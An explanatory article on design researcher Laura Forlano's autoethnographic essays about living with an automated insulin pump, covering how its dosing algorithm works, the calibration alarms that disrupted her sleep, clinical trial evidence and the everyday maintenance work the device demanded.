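# Laura Forlano's "disabled cyborg" essays on living with an automated insulin system

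## The essays and the insulin system they describe

Laura Forlano is a social scientist and design researcher at Northeastern University in Boston. She has type 1 diabetes, an autoimmune disease that destroys the body's ability to make insulin, so people with it must take insulin for life. Forlano wears an insulin pump, which delivers insulin through a tube under the skin. A glucose sensor under her skin sends out an estimate of her blood sugar every few minutes. From 2018 to 2022, she used a system in which software automatically adjusted part of her insulin. In her essays, she writes that the system kept her alive but that living with it also harmed her.

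She began writing about her devices in 2015, some two years after she started wearing them. By then she had a doctorate in communications and a career spent studying other technologies, among them driverless cars and smart cities. Her main texts on the subject are:

- *Hacking the Feminist Disabled Body* (2016), a paper in the Journal of Peer Production's *Feminism and (un)hacking* (2016). The issue's editors, writing under one pen name as SSL Nagbot, in *Feminist Hacking/Making*, present it as a case of hacking for self-care in managing a disease.
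- *Data Rituals in Intimate Infrastructures* (2017), on the daily practices, which she calls data rituals, that her pump and sensor required of her before the automated system arrived.
- *The Danger of Intimate Algorithms* (2020), an essay in the magazine Public Books, to which she credits her phrase "sleeping like a sensor".
- *Dispatches on Humanity from a Disabled Cyborg* (2022), which sets her experience with "smart" medical devices against a long history of dehumanization.
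- *Living Intimately with Machines* (2023), which asks whether AI can be disabled. Its central proposal supplied the headline of Northeastern University's *Reframing disability as ‘a property of both humans and machines’*.
- *Cyborg* (2024), a book with Danya Glabau that approaches AI through critical data studies, a field concerned with the social consequences of data and the systems built on it.
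- *Living in an Algorithmic Error* (2026), based on a keynote she gave in Taipei in December 2025, which combines a performance script of her pump's messages with the lessons she draws from ten years of such devices.

The work has readers outside design. The health humanities journal Synapsis (April 2026) ran an essay whose author used Forlano's idea of cyborg disability to explain an unease with how people talk about AI.

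### Why insulin is hard to dose

Insulin moves sugar from the blood into the body's cells. A healthy pancreas releases it continuously, in the amount the body needs. A person with type 1 diabetes has to estimate that amount in advance and cannot remove a dose once it is under the skin. The pump Forlano wore in 2017 was set to count each dose as active for four hours, so the wrong dose at dinner could still be affecting her blood sugar at bedtime.

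Too large a dose of insulin lowers blood sugar, which within hours can cause confusion, collapse or a coma. Forlano had frequent severe lows before she had a pump and sensor. In an episode of The Good Robot podcast, *Feminism, Disability, and the Politics of Technology with Laura Forlano*, she read from her notes of that time. She would wake drenched in sweat. Her face would go numb while she was teaching, and she would suddenly be unable to feel her legs while walking down the street. She often went to sleep hoping she would wake up in the morning.

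Too little insulin also causes illness. One night in August 2022, Forlano woke at 3:30 with nausea and dangerously high blood sugar. She gave herself insulin every half hour, but it had no effect. The small tube that should have entered her skin had slid under its adhesive tape, and she had gone nearly 12 hours without insulin. She needed almost a week to recover. No dosing software could have corrected this, because the insulin from the pump never reached her body.

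The right amount of insulin also keeps changing. In the 2017 essay, Forlano lists coffee, exercise, stress, a coming cold and her period among the things that can raise her blood sugar. Heavy meals late in the evening can raise it too. Insulin works better when taken at least fifteen minutes before eating, which is awkward in a restaurant when the food has just arrived.

### From injections to Auto Mode

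Forlano's doctors diagnosed type 2 diabetes in March 2011 and corrected the diagnosis to type 1 in July 2012. Until the summer of 2013 she pricked a finger, read a meter, worked out the dose in her head and injected the insulin with a pen. That autumn she moved to the MiniMed 530G, an insulin pump made by Medtronic. Like other pumps, it gave a steady background dose and extra doses at meals. The background dose followed a timetable with set times at midnight, 3 a.m., 6 a.m. and 4:30 p.m., and she pressed buttons to give the meal doses.

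The only thing the 530G could do without her was stop the insulin when her blood sugar fell below a set threshold. It could not give more insulin when her blood sugar was high. In its guide to the MiniMed 630G, another pump with this kind of feature, Medtronic gives the length of the stop as two hours and warns that a prolonged suspension raises the risk of ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when insulin runs short.

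Forlano probably got little use even from the Medtronic pump's shut-off. The sensor she describes in 2017 came from a different company, Dexcom, and the two proprietary systems worked together only through outside applications for uploading data. A falling number on the Dexcom monitor could not trigger the shut-off, so she had to read the number on one device and press the buttons on the other.

The MiniMed 670G, which she used from 2018 to 2022, put an algorithm in that position. She dates its introduction to 2018, but it was on the US market before she got it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first approved it on September 28, 2016, according to the agency's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2018). *Study Design and Data Analysis of Artificial Pancreas Device Systems* lists its five parts as a pump, a sensor, a transmitter, a tool for inserting the sensor and a fingerstick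 meter. Specialists call this a hybrid closed-loop system. The loop is closed because sensor readings determine the background dose. The system is a hybrid because the user still has to program the insulin for meals, as *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* explains. Medtronic called the automatic setting Auto Mode.

### One turn of the loop

The sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin. According to Medtronic's *Getting started with continuous glucose monitoring (CGM)*, it provides up to 288 readings every 24 hours, or one every five minutes. The transmitter sends each reading to the pump, where the algorithm compares it with a target. Medtronic's *About Auto Mode* gives the target as 120 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), with a temporary setting of 150 for exercise. The algorithm calculates a new background dose from the comparison and recent insulin needs, and the pump delivers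 it. The calculation repeats with each new reading. A guide for school nurses on the City of Edinburgh Council's website also gives a five-minute interval for the dose.

The calculation itself is of a kind that engineers have long used in industrial control. The review *Severe Hypoglycemia* identifies it as a proportional-integral-derivative controller with insulin feedback. Medtronic's version is proprietary, but the textbook form is short. Let *e* be the latest sensor reading minus the target. Then:

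background dose = (A × *e*) + (B × the running total of *e* over time) + (C × the speed at which *e* is changing) − an allowance for insulin still active in the body

A, B and C are constants that set how strongly each term counts. A reading of 180 is 60 above the target, so the first term raises the dose. If blood sugar has been high all afternoon, the second term raises it further. If blood sugar is already dropping fast, the third term lowers the dose. The allowance at the end guards against stacking doses, since insulin from an hour ago is still working.

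The algorithm cannot foresee meals, so in Auto Mode the user has to enter the carbohydrates in her food beforehand and deliver a dose to cover them. She also has to calibrate the sensor by pricking her finger and entering the result. Medtronic requires at least one calibration every 12 hours and recommends three or four a day. If a fingerstick comes out above 150, the pump may recommend an extra dose. According to *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*, the 670G's sensor label required a confirming fingerstick before anyone used the sensor to dose insulin. The algorithm, however, used the same sensor to set the background dose all day.

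Auto Mode also has limits. According to Forlano's records, at 4:15 p.m. on July 1, 2019, her pump displayed a message that Auto Mode had been at minimum delivery for two and a half hours and that she must enter a blood glucose reading to continue in it. Minimum delivery meant that the algorithm had cut her background insulin as far as it could, and it had kept it there since about 1:45.

Two situations could produce that message. Her blood sugar might really have been low or falling the whole time, in which case cutting insulin had not been enough and she might need food. Or the sensor might have been reading too low, in which case the algorithm had been withholding insulin she needed while her blood sugar climbed. The algorithm could not distinguish between the two because the sensor was its only continuous source of information about her blood. She could find out which it was by testing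 a drop of blood on a strip. By interrupting her, the time limit stopped a bad sensor from controlling the dose indefinitely.

At 8:20 that evening, a second message reported that Auto Mode had been at maximum delivery for four hours, and again required a reading. If the messages are accurate, the system went from minimum to maximum delivery at about 4:20, within roughly five minutes of the first alert. Perhaps the fingerstick showed that the sensor had been reading far too low, or perhaps she had eaten. The published excerpt has no glucose values for that day, so the cause is unclear. The system required her input twice in just over four hours while it was nominally running by itself.

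Without the reading, the pump switches from Auto Mode to Manual Mode, in which background insulin follows rates the user has chosen, much as on the 530G. The 670G can still suspend delivery in Manual Mode when glucose is low or approaching a low level. Auto Mode also depends on a working sensor. When Forlano's sensor expired on the morning of July 7, the replacement needed up to two hours to warm up and then a calibration before it could guide dosing.

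Medtronic discontinued the 670G in 2021, while Forlano was still using hers, and sold the 770G, which ran the same algorithm on newer hardware. Its later system, the 780G, can work with a sensor that needs no calibration. In *Glycemic Outcomes During Early Use of the MiniMed™ 780G*, people using that combination dropped out of automatic mode about once every ten days. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025) nevertheless treats the 780G as a supplement to the 670G's original approval.

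### What automation did for blood sugar

The pivotal trial behind that original approval followed 94 adults and 30 adolescents with type 1 diabetes for three months. It had no control group; researchers compared each participant's results on the 670G with their results beforehand. The main measure was time in range, the share of the day that glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that time in range rose from 69% to 74% in adults and from 60% to 67% in adolescents. No participant had severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis.

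The gains look modest but real when converted to hours. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* puts them at 1.2 more hours in range per day for adults and 1.7 for adolescents. Time below 70 mg/dL fell by 43 minutes a day among adults and 22 among adolescents.

A before-and-after study cannot separate the device's effect from those of other changes that come with joining a trial, such as closer attention from clinicians and from the participants themselves. The 124 people were followed for three months, which is only about 31 years of use in total, so the absence of severe lows is reassuring but does not establish how rare they are. A randomized crossover trial, in which each participant spends a period on each treatment in random order, gives better evidence that closed-loop control itself causes the improvement. *Severe Hypoglycemia* reports one such trial in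 adolescents, in which closed-loop control increased time in range and reduced time in the low range, by day and by night.

Forlano agrees that the device worked on blood sugar. She told The Good Robot that it had "nearly eliminated" the extreme lows that used to wake her, and she called the fear of frequent severe lows a thing of the past. Her complaint is that the device then woke her because it needed calibration.

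Her comparison covers more than one change of device. The terrifying nights were before autumn 2013, when she was on injections. By 2017, a year before any algorithm adjusted her insulin, she was already describing them as something from before she had a sensor. She still had low readings at night, but an alarm or her husband could now catch them. The sensor and the ordinary pump must therefore account for some of the improvement. Her account cannot show how much Auto Mode added, and the trial is the better guide to that.

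### Emails in the night

Forlano calls her method autoethnography, research in which the author studies her own documented experience. Her notes for the 2026 essay run from 2018 to 2025. Some began as one-sentence emails she sent herself after the system woke her, which she expanded the next day or the next time she sat down to write. Her other source is the pump's Alarm History, from which she transcribed the 286 alerts and alarms of July 2019 exactly as they appeared.

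The Alarm History and the field notes deserve different degrees of trust. The Alarm History has times and fixed wording, and a reader can check it against Medtronic's published rules, as with the two messages of July 1. The field notes record things no device stores, such as fear or exhaustion, but Forlano shaped them afterwards, and she is open about bringing the outlook of feminist studies of science and technology to them. That training helped her notice things other patients might miss, but it may also have inclined her to see burdens and power where another user would see a chore.

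The most obvious objection to the essays is that they describe one person's experience. Another patient with the same pump might have slept well, and *Severe Hypoglycemia* states that closed-loop systems allow enough sleep. Forlano is also not a typical patient. In 2017 she listed her advantages as a tenured post, health insurance, money for supplies, a partner who takes good care of her and an endocrinologist five minutes' walk away. She writes that when she first tried to publish on the subject, even the most experimental journals wanted her to write her body out of the narrative.

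Forlano said on the podcast that her notes are meant as research on how humans live with technological systems, and are not meant to be confessional or even necessarily personal. This is a good answer to the editors, because a study of the relation between a person and a machine has to include the person's body. It is a weaker answer to the worry about numbers. A careful single case can establish that an approved device, while doing its medical job, imposed a particular burden on someone well placed to cope with it, but it would take surveys and trials to find out how many other users carried the same burden.

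## Alarms, calibration and lost sleep

### Sunday, July 7, 2019

Forlano's pump displayed "Calibrate now", a prompt for a fingerstick, at 6:06, 7:11 and 8:16 one morning. The 65-minute intervals suggest that the reminder repeats until the user enters a reading, though Forlano does not say whether she had answered the first one.

The sensor expired at 8:56, so a calibration at 6:06 would have corrected a sensor with less than three hours left to run. At 9:34 the pump displayed two messages. One reported a lost signal and instructed her to move the pump closer to the transmitter. The other reported that a sensor had connected, and she had to choose between starting a new sensor and reconnecting the old one. The new sensor began warming up at 9:39. "Calibrate now" returned at 11:34, followed at 11:58 by "BG required", a request for a blood glucose reading.

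The first message about her body, "Alert on low," came at 3:49 in the afternoon. It means that she should check her blood sugar and, if it is low, eat or drink something sugary. The alert came again at 4:14. At 6:04, about six hours after the midday messages, she had to calibrate again. Medtronic allows at most 12 hours between calibrations, but according to *Current Diabetes Technology*, a 2019 review, users must also calibrate whenever the pump alerts them to.

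The last message, at 10:19 p.m., reported that 20 units of insulin remained and that the reservoir, the cartridge that holds the insulin, needed changing. This was hardly an emergency, since 2.9 units would last just over five hours on her earlier pump's settings, and at that rate 20 units would last about a day and a half without meals. But she had to decide at bedtime whether to change the reservoir then or wait until morning.

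Over the whole month, Forlano counted 286 alerts and alarms, about nine a day. She classes 65 of them (23%) as urgent medical issues that needed treatment and 221 (77%) as commands to take care of the machine. She adds that the machine's functioning is also an urgent medical issue. She is right, because if she ignores calibration alerts for long enough, the algorithm stops setting her insulin.

The total of 221 messages is only a rough measure of the work involved, because one task may have prompted several messages. If the three early messages of July 7 were one reminder repeated, a single fingerstick would have dealt with all three. Low alerts repeat too, so the proportion is more reliable than the total. Some messages also fit both categories. The minimum-delivery alert of July 1, for example, could have meant a real low or a bad sensor.

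The count also does not show how many messages came at night. None of the thirteen on July 7 came between midnight and 6 a.m. Forlano's field notes are the main evidence about her nights.

### Two reasons to wake someone

Alarms for low blood sugar were waking Forlano before she had the 670G. In her 2017 essay, she describes standing in the kitchen at 4:11 a.m., drinking juice so that her Dexcom monitor would stop beeping. It showed 52 mg/dL, which is very low, but she felt fine. A fingerstick at 4:30 read 65, which is also low, so the alarm was exaggerated but not false. The juice and the 19 minutes between the readings may explain part of the difference. On other nights, her fingersticks read 20 to 60 points higher than the sensor, and she had no need to be awake.

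Sometimes the alarm woke Forlano's husband but not her, and he got up to pour her orange juice. *Hypoglycaemia in type 1 diabetes*, a 2018 review, notes that night alarms may disturb partners more than the person wearing the device, who often sleeps through them.

In the 2026 essay, Forlano writes that such alarms on her later system depended on a threshold that counted a reading of 80 as normal and 79 as too low. At 80 she might be in a beautiful dream, while 79 meant several hours of interrupted sleep and a day as a "T1D zombie". Both readings are within the 70 to 180 range that the clinical trials counted as good, so an alarm at 79 is an early warning. It gives her time to eat before her blood sugar becomes dangerously low, but it also wakes her on nights when her blood sugar would never have fallen that far.

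A fixed threshold applied to an imperfect sensor will always produce some false alerts. Suppose that a sensor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL, and that a sleeper's true blood sugar is steady at 90. The chance that any one reading falls below 80 is:

P(reading < 80) = Φ((80 − 90) / 10) = Φ(−1) ≈ 16%

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve below a given point. The sensor takes twelve readings an hour. If each error were independent of the last, the chance of at least one false alert within an hour would be close to 90%. Errors tend to persist from one reading to the next, so the true figure would be lower, but an eight-hour night has 96 readings.

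Lowering the threshold to 70 would cut the chance of a false alert to about 2% per reading, but the alarm would miss more real lows. If the sleeper's true blood sugar were 65, it would miss the low on 31% of readings with the threshold at 70, compared with 7% at 80. These figures are invented, but any change to the threshold involves the same trade-off between false alarms and missed lows. Reducing both requires a better sensor.

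Sensor readings are also delayed, because glucose in the fluid under the skin lags behind glucose in the blood by 5 to 15 minutes, according to slides from the American College of Physicians. After someone drinks a glass of juice, the sensor can keep reporting a low that has already passed.

Calibration makes the sensor more accurate and so should reduce false alerts. But the 670G also sounded an alarm for calibration, sometimes when nothing was wrong with Forlano's blood sugar. She told The Good Robot that this kind of interruption "feeds data to the algorithm rather than sugar to the body". In principle, a user could calibrate at bedtime and again after waking, and sleep undisturbed in between. But the pump could require a fingerstick sooner, and Auto Mode's time limits on minimum and maximum insulin delivery could also trigger one.

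### "Sleeping like a sensor"

Forlano says that from 2018 to 2022, calibration kept her from sleeping through the night more than a few times a week. She developed what she calls a genuine fear of sleeping. Her sleep was disrupted even on nights when no alarm woke her, and she became convinced that she was "sleeping like a sensor", in shorter stretches that mimicked the system. She links the long loss of sleep to anxiety, irritability and depression. On the podcast she said that "the AI system that's keeping me alive is also ruining my life."

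Forlano could observe for herself that alarms often woke her. Her belief that her sleep had taken on the rhythm of the machine is about her physiology, and she offers no sleep recordings to support it. Someone who expects an alarm may sleep lightly without copying any pattern, and high or low blood sugar can also disturb sleep. Testing the idea would require recording her sleep for some weeks, with Auto Mode on and off, and comparing the awakenings with the pump's log.

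Her trouble sleeping also began before Auto Mode. In 2017 she reported that the Dexcom monitor consistently kept her and her husband from sleeping through the night, and that she was irritable and found it hard to concentrate the next day. The monitor's phone app buzzed if she had not entered a fingerstick for twelve hours. By her account, the 670G made her sleep problems much worse, and it tied the fingersticks to the automatic dosing of her insulin.

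### What happened to other users

The closest parallel to her account is a sleep study described in diaTribe's *How Can Automated Insulin Delivery Affect Your Sleep?* Over eight months, researchers compared people using auto mode with people using manual mode, and asked them to record for two weeks when they went to bed and got up. Overnight time in range averaged 90.3% in auto mode and 78.7% in manual mode. The auto mode group also had significantly fewer alarms for low blood sugar, but reported significantly lower sleep quality.

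This result matches Forlano's complaint, since the same people had better blood sugar and worse sleep. It is also hard to reconcile with the general claim in *Severe Hypoglycemia* that closed-loop systems allow enough sleep. Low alarms cannot explain the result, since the auto mode group had fewer of them. But people rated their own sleep and knew which mode they were using, so the study does not show that the algorithm caused the difference.

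Many people stopped using the 670G. *Closed-loop systems*, a 2024 review, reports that 33% of adults had stopped after 12 months and 30% of children after six. The main reasons included sensor error alerts, excess alarms, and too much work with calibrations and fingersticks. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2022 review, reports that up to a third of users of a first-generation system stopped using the algorithm within three to six months, and that 31% of one diverse group of adults never turned it on. It also lists problems with insurance payment and supplies among the reasons for stopping, so not everyone stopped because of alarms.

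People who kept their systems often used auto mode less over time. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* followed 71 children who started on a hybrid closed-loop system. They spent 78% of the time in auto mode at four weeks, 69% at three months and 63% at six months. Ten eventually stopped. Nearly all had used a glucose sensor before, so unfamiliarity with sensors is an unlikely explanation.

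Alarms can also fail because people hear so many that they stop responding, which clinicians call alarm fatigue. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit*, a December 2025 review, cites an anonymous survey in which about 25% of parents and caregivers admitted to not responding when a child's sensor alarm went off repeatedly. It also reports that 40% of young users of hybrid closed-loop systems named alarms as a problem. A needless alarm at 4 a.m. therefore takes away an hour's sleep and also makes the next alarm easier to ignore.

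Not everyone had Forlano's experience. *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system* describes children who moved from injections to the 670G with ten days of structured training. None dropped out during the next three months, and the median child wore the sensor 92% of the time. Good training may ease the burden, but three months is too short to tell whether these families would still use the system after a year. Volunteers for such studies also tend to be more motivated than other patients.

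The technology helped some families sleep again. In Scientific American's *How Diabetes Tech Helped One Mom Get a Good Night’s Sleep*, a mother recalls that she and her husband at first set alarms for almost every hour of the night to check their son's blood sugar, and that newer devices let them all sleep. Even several alarms a night would be a relief compared with hourly checks, but Forlano was comparing her nights with those of someone who had always slept well.

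At least one other automated system had a lower dropout rate than the 670G. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* followed users of Loop, an open-source system. Only 14% stopped sending data within six months, and 3% were known to have given it up. People who go to the trouble of setting up such a system are unusually committed, which biases the comparison in Loop's favor. Still, the studies make it implausible that Forlano was the only user who had trouble with the 670G, though they do not establish how many others lost as much sleep as she did.

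### The 2020 essay and the trials it overlooks

In "The Danger of Intimate Algorithms", Forlano uses her experience to call for regulation. According to *AI and Sleepless Nights* (Gecan, 2020), the essay connects her loss of sleep on the 670G with a lack of checks and balances. Forlano's central factual claim is that medical device companies, unlike drug makers, do not have to run clinical trials to evaluate side effects before they sell their products.

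The claim is correct for many devices but wrong about how Forlano's own pump, the 670G, reached the market. A manufacturer can often get FDA clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. The 670G instead went through premarket approval, the agency's strictest route for devices. The evidence included the three-month pivotal trial, which counted severe lows and ketoacidosis, the side effects a doctor would worry about first.

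It is more accurate about the harm she had in mind. The trial's headline results were about blood sugar and don't show whether participants slept. Average HbA1c, a blood test that reflects glucose over the previous two to three months, fell from 7.4% to 6.9%, and time in range rose.

A later trial required families to take on much of the burden in order to take part. *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children* enrolled 111 children aged 7 to 13, who used the pump in Manual Mode for two weeks and then in Auto Mode for three months, with no control group. Their families had to do four to six fingersticks a day, calibrate whenever the system prompted them, and have an adult with the child every night. A parent who got up for each alarm would have contributed to a good safety record, but the trial would not have counted the lost sleep against the device.

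The trials were also short. Three months is too early to see how many adults will have given up by twelve, and the Australian children were still reducing their use of auto mode after three months. Problems that appear later are harder to correct. Darrow, Kesselheim and Redberg argue that increasingly flexible approval requirements in the United States leave more uncertainty about unforeseen risks. Once a device is on sale, regulators are reluctant to reverse their decisions, and randomized trials are difficult to run.

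Forlano wants the government to make companies take the social, cultural and psychological effects of "smart" devices more seriously, as potential risks. She sees no point in a device that repairs the body while wearing down the mind. That goes too far, since by her own account the pump nearly ended her severe lows. But her demand is reasonable and would not be hard to meet. The sleep study needed little more than a diary and a questionnaire. In the children's trial, families uploaded pump data every two weeks, and Medtronic could probably have used it to count the nighttime alarms.

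The essay also has a wider political purpose, and Gecan presents its other suggestions as ways to promote agency and equity as algorithms spread through society. Forlano writes that people who cannot sleep cannot dream. She means this partly as a metaphor, because she thinks people must be able to imagine fairer systems to build them.

### Would a newer system have let her sleep?

A reader could object that Forlano is describing an obsolete machine. The sensors that doctors now prescribe often need no routine calibration. The American College of Physicians lists the Dexcom G7 and Libre 3, both from 2022 to 2024, as factory-calibrated, along with Abbott's FreeStyle Libre from as early as 2017. Sensors that avoided routine fingersticks therefore existed two years before the July 2019 log, but Forlano's system did not use one. *Closed-loop systems* credits Medtronic's 780G with easing many of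 the problems that drove people away from the 670G.

The automation has advanced too. The iLet, which the FDA approved in May 2023, needs only the user's body weight to start, and accepts "small", "medium" or "large" in place of a carbohydrate count. But Scientific American's *Edward Damiano’s Bold Bet on a Bionic Cure* describes its maker and several other companies as still "inching toward" full automation. In November 2026, HCPLive's *Why People With Diabetes Deserve Choice in Technology* reported that the FDA had cleared the MiniMed Fit, a pump that sticks to the skin. It has the largest reservoir and the longest uninterrupted wear time of any such pump, so users should have to replace it less often.

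On July 7, a sensor that needed no calibration would have spared Forlano the five "Calibrate now" messages and perhaps "BG required" as well. The other seven messages concerned an expired sensor, a lost signal, a new connection, a warm-up, two lows and a nearly empty reservoir. Current devices can still produce messages of those kinds. Automatic control also still depends on the sensor. One Tandem system returns to its programmed background doses after 20 minutes without sensor data, according to slides for clinicians from Advocate Health (2026).

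Forlano replies that waiting for "the next version" is not a solution for her or the planet. The problems may look a bit different in each new system, she writes, but they persist because failure is the norm. She now throws away an even bigger piece of plastic every ten days. She also recalls that after Mattel released a Barbie with type 1 diabetes, a diabetes group on Facebook shared a joke in which the doll held a sign reading "Sensor Error".

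Her answer is sound for the four years she spent with the 670G, because a better pump in the future did nothing for her sleep in 2019. It is weaker as an argument about progress. Every device fails sometimes, but the rate of failure still matters, and an alarm every night is much worse for a sleeper than one every ten days. Comparing a month's log from her current system with the one from July 2019, sorted in the same way, would show how much has changed.

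## The work of keeping the machine running

Forlano concludes from ten years with her devices that "there is no such thing as 'automated.'" She writes that all AI systems need human labor, and that disabled people are the ones who fix their machines. The 286 messages of July 2019 show only the work that her pump prompted. Her essays also describe measuring her blood sugar, calculating doses, keeping herself supplied with insulin, sensors and spare parts, making repairs, and managing the reactions of the people around her.

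That social work takes effort, though no device log records it. Forlano's old glucose monitor once sounded a loud alarm in the middle of a lecture to warn that it would need resetting in two hours. She dismissed the alert, and about ten minutes later it went off again. She was also anxious about being seen on the beach wearing her pump. She told The Good Robot that she and the fashion designer Sky Cubacub made a bathing suit with pouches to hold the pump.

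### Cold pizza

Before she had a pump, Forlano went out to eat with some fairly new European friends. When the food arrived, she sized it up quickly to avoid attention, did some sums in her head and rushed to the restroom. She put a test strip into her meter and pricked her left little finger. She now knew her blood sugar and the carbohydrates she planned to eat, the two numbers she needed. Standing in the stall with the meter, an insulin pen and her phone, she repeated the calculation until she trusted it. Then she attached a needle to the pen, swabbed her stomach with alcohol and injected. Her friends were waiting impatiently at the table while the pizza went cold.

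No doctor or nurse had prepared Forlano to test her blood sugar and inject insulin in public restrooms, where she dropped parts on grimy floors and pricked her finger in bad light. Eventually she gave up the alcohol swabs and changed the needle once a day instead of at every injection. If she was wearing a skirt, she injected under the table.

The pump and sensor removed most of these steps. She no longer needed the pen, the needle or the trip to the restroom. The pump stored her ratio of insulin to carbohydrate, so it did the multiplication, and she could enter a meal with one thumb. She still had to estimate the carbohydrates, and looking at the pump still took her eyes off the conversation.

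Auto Mode later automated the background dose, but she still had to make that estimate. One version of her "smart" system made pizza harder to eat because it removed options she had relied on. Forlano does not name them, but one may have been the setting on many pumps that spreads a meal dose over several hours, which suits fatty food that digests slowly.

### Data rituals

Forlano calls such routines data rituals, a name that comes from the communications scholar James Carey, who contrasted two views of communication. In the transmission view, people send messages across distance to exert control. In the ritual view, communication maintains a society over time, much as a ceremony brings people together around shared beliefs. Forlano argues that most writing about health data concentrates on transmission, meaning how a device sends a reading, where the reading is stored and how to protect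 it. She wants to add what people do with their bodies and their time to get a reading, make sense of it and act on it.

A study of the data alone would have missed nearly all of the work at the restaurant, because the transmission was only one number on a meter's screen. The rest was ritual, from the hurried look at the pizza to the repeated sums in the stall.

However, Forlano's rituals only loosely fit Carey's account of ceremonies that draw people together, because hers took her away from the table just as the group wanted to start eating. They come closest to the fellowship he describes when someone else takes part.

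### Four experiences of time

In the same essay, Forlano borrows the idea of crip time from the disability scholar Alison Kafer, who uses it to mean adjusting expectations about time to suit disabled people instead of making them keep up. Forlano describes four experiences of time with her devices.

When her blood sugar is high, Forlano chews slowly and puts off each bite so that the insulin has time to work. At a one-hour business lunch, her companion may finish before she has eaten more than a few mouthfuls. She grabs juice or fruit if her blood sugar is falling fast, hoping to recover in time to carry on the conversation. If it still drops too low, she may have to rest for several hours.

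Forlano calls some of her nights liminal time, or in-between time. She is awake because a device needs attention, and her body and the machine have to get back in sync. The fourth experience is shared time, when someone close to her follows the same readings and does some of the checking.

Kafer's definition of crip time fits only some of this. The business lunch still ends after an hour, and Forlano adapts by chewing slowly and worrying about her manners. Her meals mostly show why crip time is needed. A companion who stayed until she had finished would be a better example of bending the clock.

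### A broken cap and a misplaced tube

On the last day of the semester in December 2021, Forlano got a low battery alert at 11:45 a.m. She still had to eat lunch before teaching at 2. She unscrewed the battery cap with a quarter, put in a new battery and screwed the cap back on, but the screen stayed dark. Then she noticed that a small copper-colored piece of metal had fallen off the cap onto the table.

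The company's technical support could deliver a new cap the next day at the earliest, though her 2026 essay gives the wait as several days. She bought superglue at a pharmacy and glued the piece back on, but it made no difference. Then a local diabetes trainer called. He had taught her to use the system three years earlier and had recognized her name, and he had some spare caps. He met her at the pharmacy at 2:45, and the pump came back on. She had been disconnected for about three hours, her longest time without it in seven years. As she walked to lunch, the pump buzzed with a new message, "calibrate now".

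The system had detected only a low battery, since a pump without power cannot report what is wrong with it. Forlano found the fault by looking at the table. Her account does not mention an insulin pen, the usual backup when a pump fails. A pen would have made the wait less dangerous.

The second failure, one night in August 2022, began with routine maintenance. A misplaced tube left Forlano without insulin for nearly 12 hours. She had been on a delayed train home after weeks of travel, worried about running out of insulin, when her pump started buzzing. As soon as she got home, she changed the insulin cartridge and tubing, then went to bed without dinner.

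Forlano woke ill at 3:30 a.m. By about 5, repeated doses of insulin had had no effect, and she guessed that none was getting into her body. She changed the tubing again. Her blood sugar had still not moved at 7:30, but by 8:15 it was coming down, and at 9 she fell asleep. Later that day she removed the first infusion site and found the tube lying under the tape. Humidity in the apartment had kept the adhesive from sticking.

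Forlano's readings showed high blood sugar, but she mentions no alarm that identified the cause. A pump can measure how much insulin it pushes out, but it cannot directly detect whether the insulin entered the body or leaked out under the tape. If Auto Mode was running that night, its estimate of active insulin would have been wrong, because it would have counted doses that never reached her blood. She worked out the fault herself, while ill, from seeing that repeated doses had no effect.

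Both failures were rare, and she describes the second as her first such gap in ten years. They are good evidence of how much can depend on the user when something breaks, but not of how often that happens.

### Her husband, strangers and T1D/sign

After Forlano moved her sensor readings to a phone app in May 2016, her husband could see them on his own phone. Soon afterwards, while they were sitting in the same room, he texted her "BG [blood glucose] holding @ 134". On busy days when he cannot reach her by phone, he looks at the number and sometimes texts to let her know he is checking. Forlano sees this as everyday care, and it relieves her of some of the constant checking. She recognizes that a partner could also use the readings to control her, for example by scolding her for something she ate.

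Earle and Shew (2024) note in *Cyborg-Technology Relations* that a parent, carer or doctor can often see a sensor user's readings in real time. Forlano's husband tells her when he looks at hers, and she welcomes it. The app would send the same number to a parent, but a teenager whose parents follow every reading may have much less say because the relationship is different.

Data sharing can also fail for everyone at once. Earle and Shew recount a Dexcom server malfunction that kept alarms from sounding over the Thanksgiving weekend of 2019. Some parents woke to find that their children's blood sugar had gone low overnight. Kaziunas, Lindtner and colleagues studied groups that open up commercial diabetes devices and their data, and likewise found collaborative care alongside what they call "radical dependencies". Forlano's favorable verdict on sharing is convincing for her own marriage, but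 for other families the answer depends on whether the person wearing the sensor can refuse to share, and on what the family does when the alarms stop.

Other help came from people she hardly knew. One year Forlano chose the wrong health insurance and could barely afford insulin for the remaining six months. She turned to people with type 1 diabetes on Twitter, and within a week an acquaintance she had never met left six bottles for her at a hotel's front desk. She rightly calls this mutual aid and solidarity, but she was also lucky. A patient without her connections might have run short, and an automated system cannot work without insulin.

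In spring 2024, after what she describes as many years of isolation, Forlano founded T1D/sign, a group for scholars, designers and artists. It has grown to more than 30 members in five countries and meets monthly on Zoom. Its first collaboration was a conference workshop.

### Responsibility without authority

Other researchers describe similar labor. Earle and Shew use the term cyborg maintenance for the work of keeping bodies and their devices working. In their example, someone with a glucose sensor has to be her own technician, moving the sensor to a new spot each week, taping it down and checking that it works. This example is illustrative rather than drawn from interviews, and the first-hand experience in their paper is of a prosthetic leg. *Being on standby*, a study of maintenance in chronic disease, adds that patients must always be ready to repair, replace, recharge or reconnect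 their devices.

*Letter from the Editors*, by Houston, Rosner and colleagues, places Forlano's idea of the "user-repairer" within wider research on repair. Their 2017 journal issue also covers people who mend phones in Kampala and maintain supercomputers at Los Alamos. The editors object to treating the moment of design as the only interesting part of an object's life. Forlano's pump is a good example of their point, because its usefulness on any given day depended on what she had done to it since she took it out of the box.

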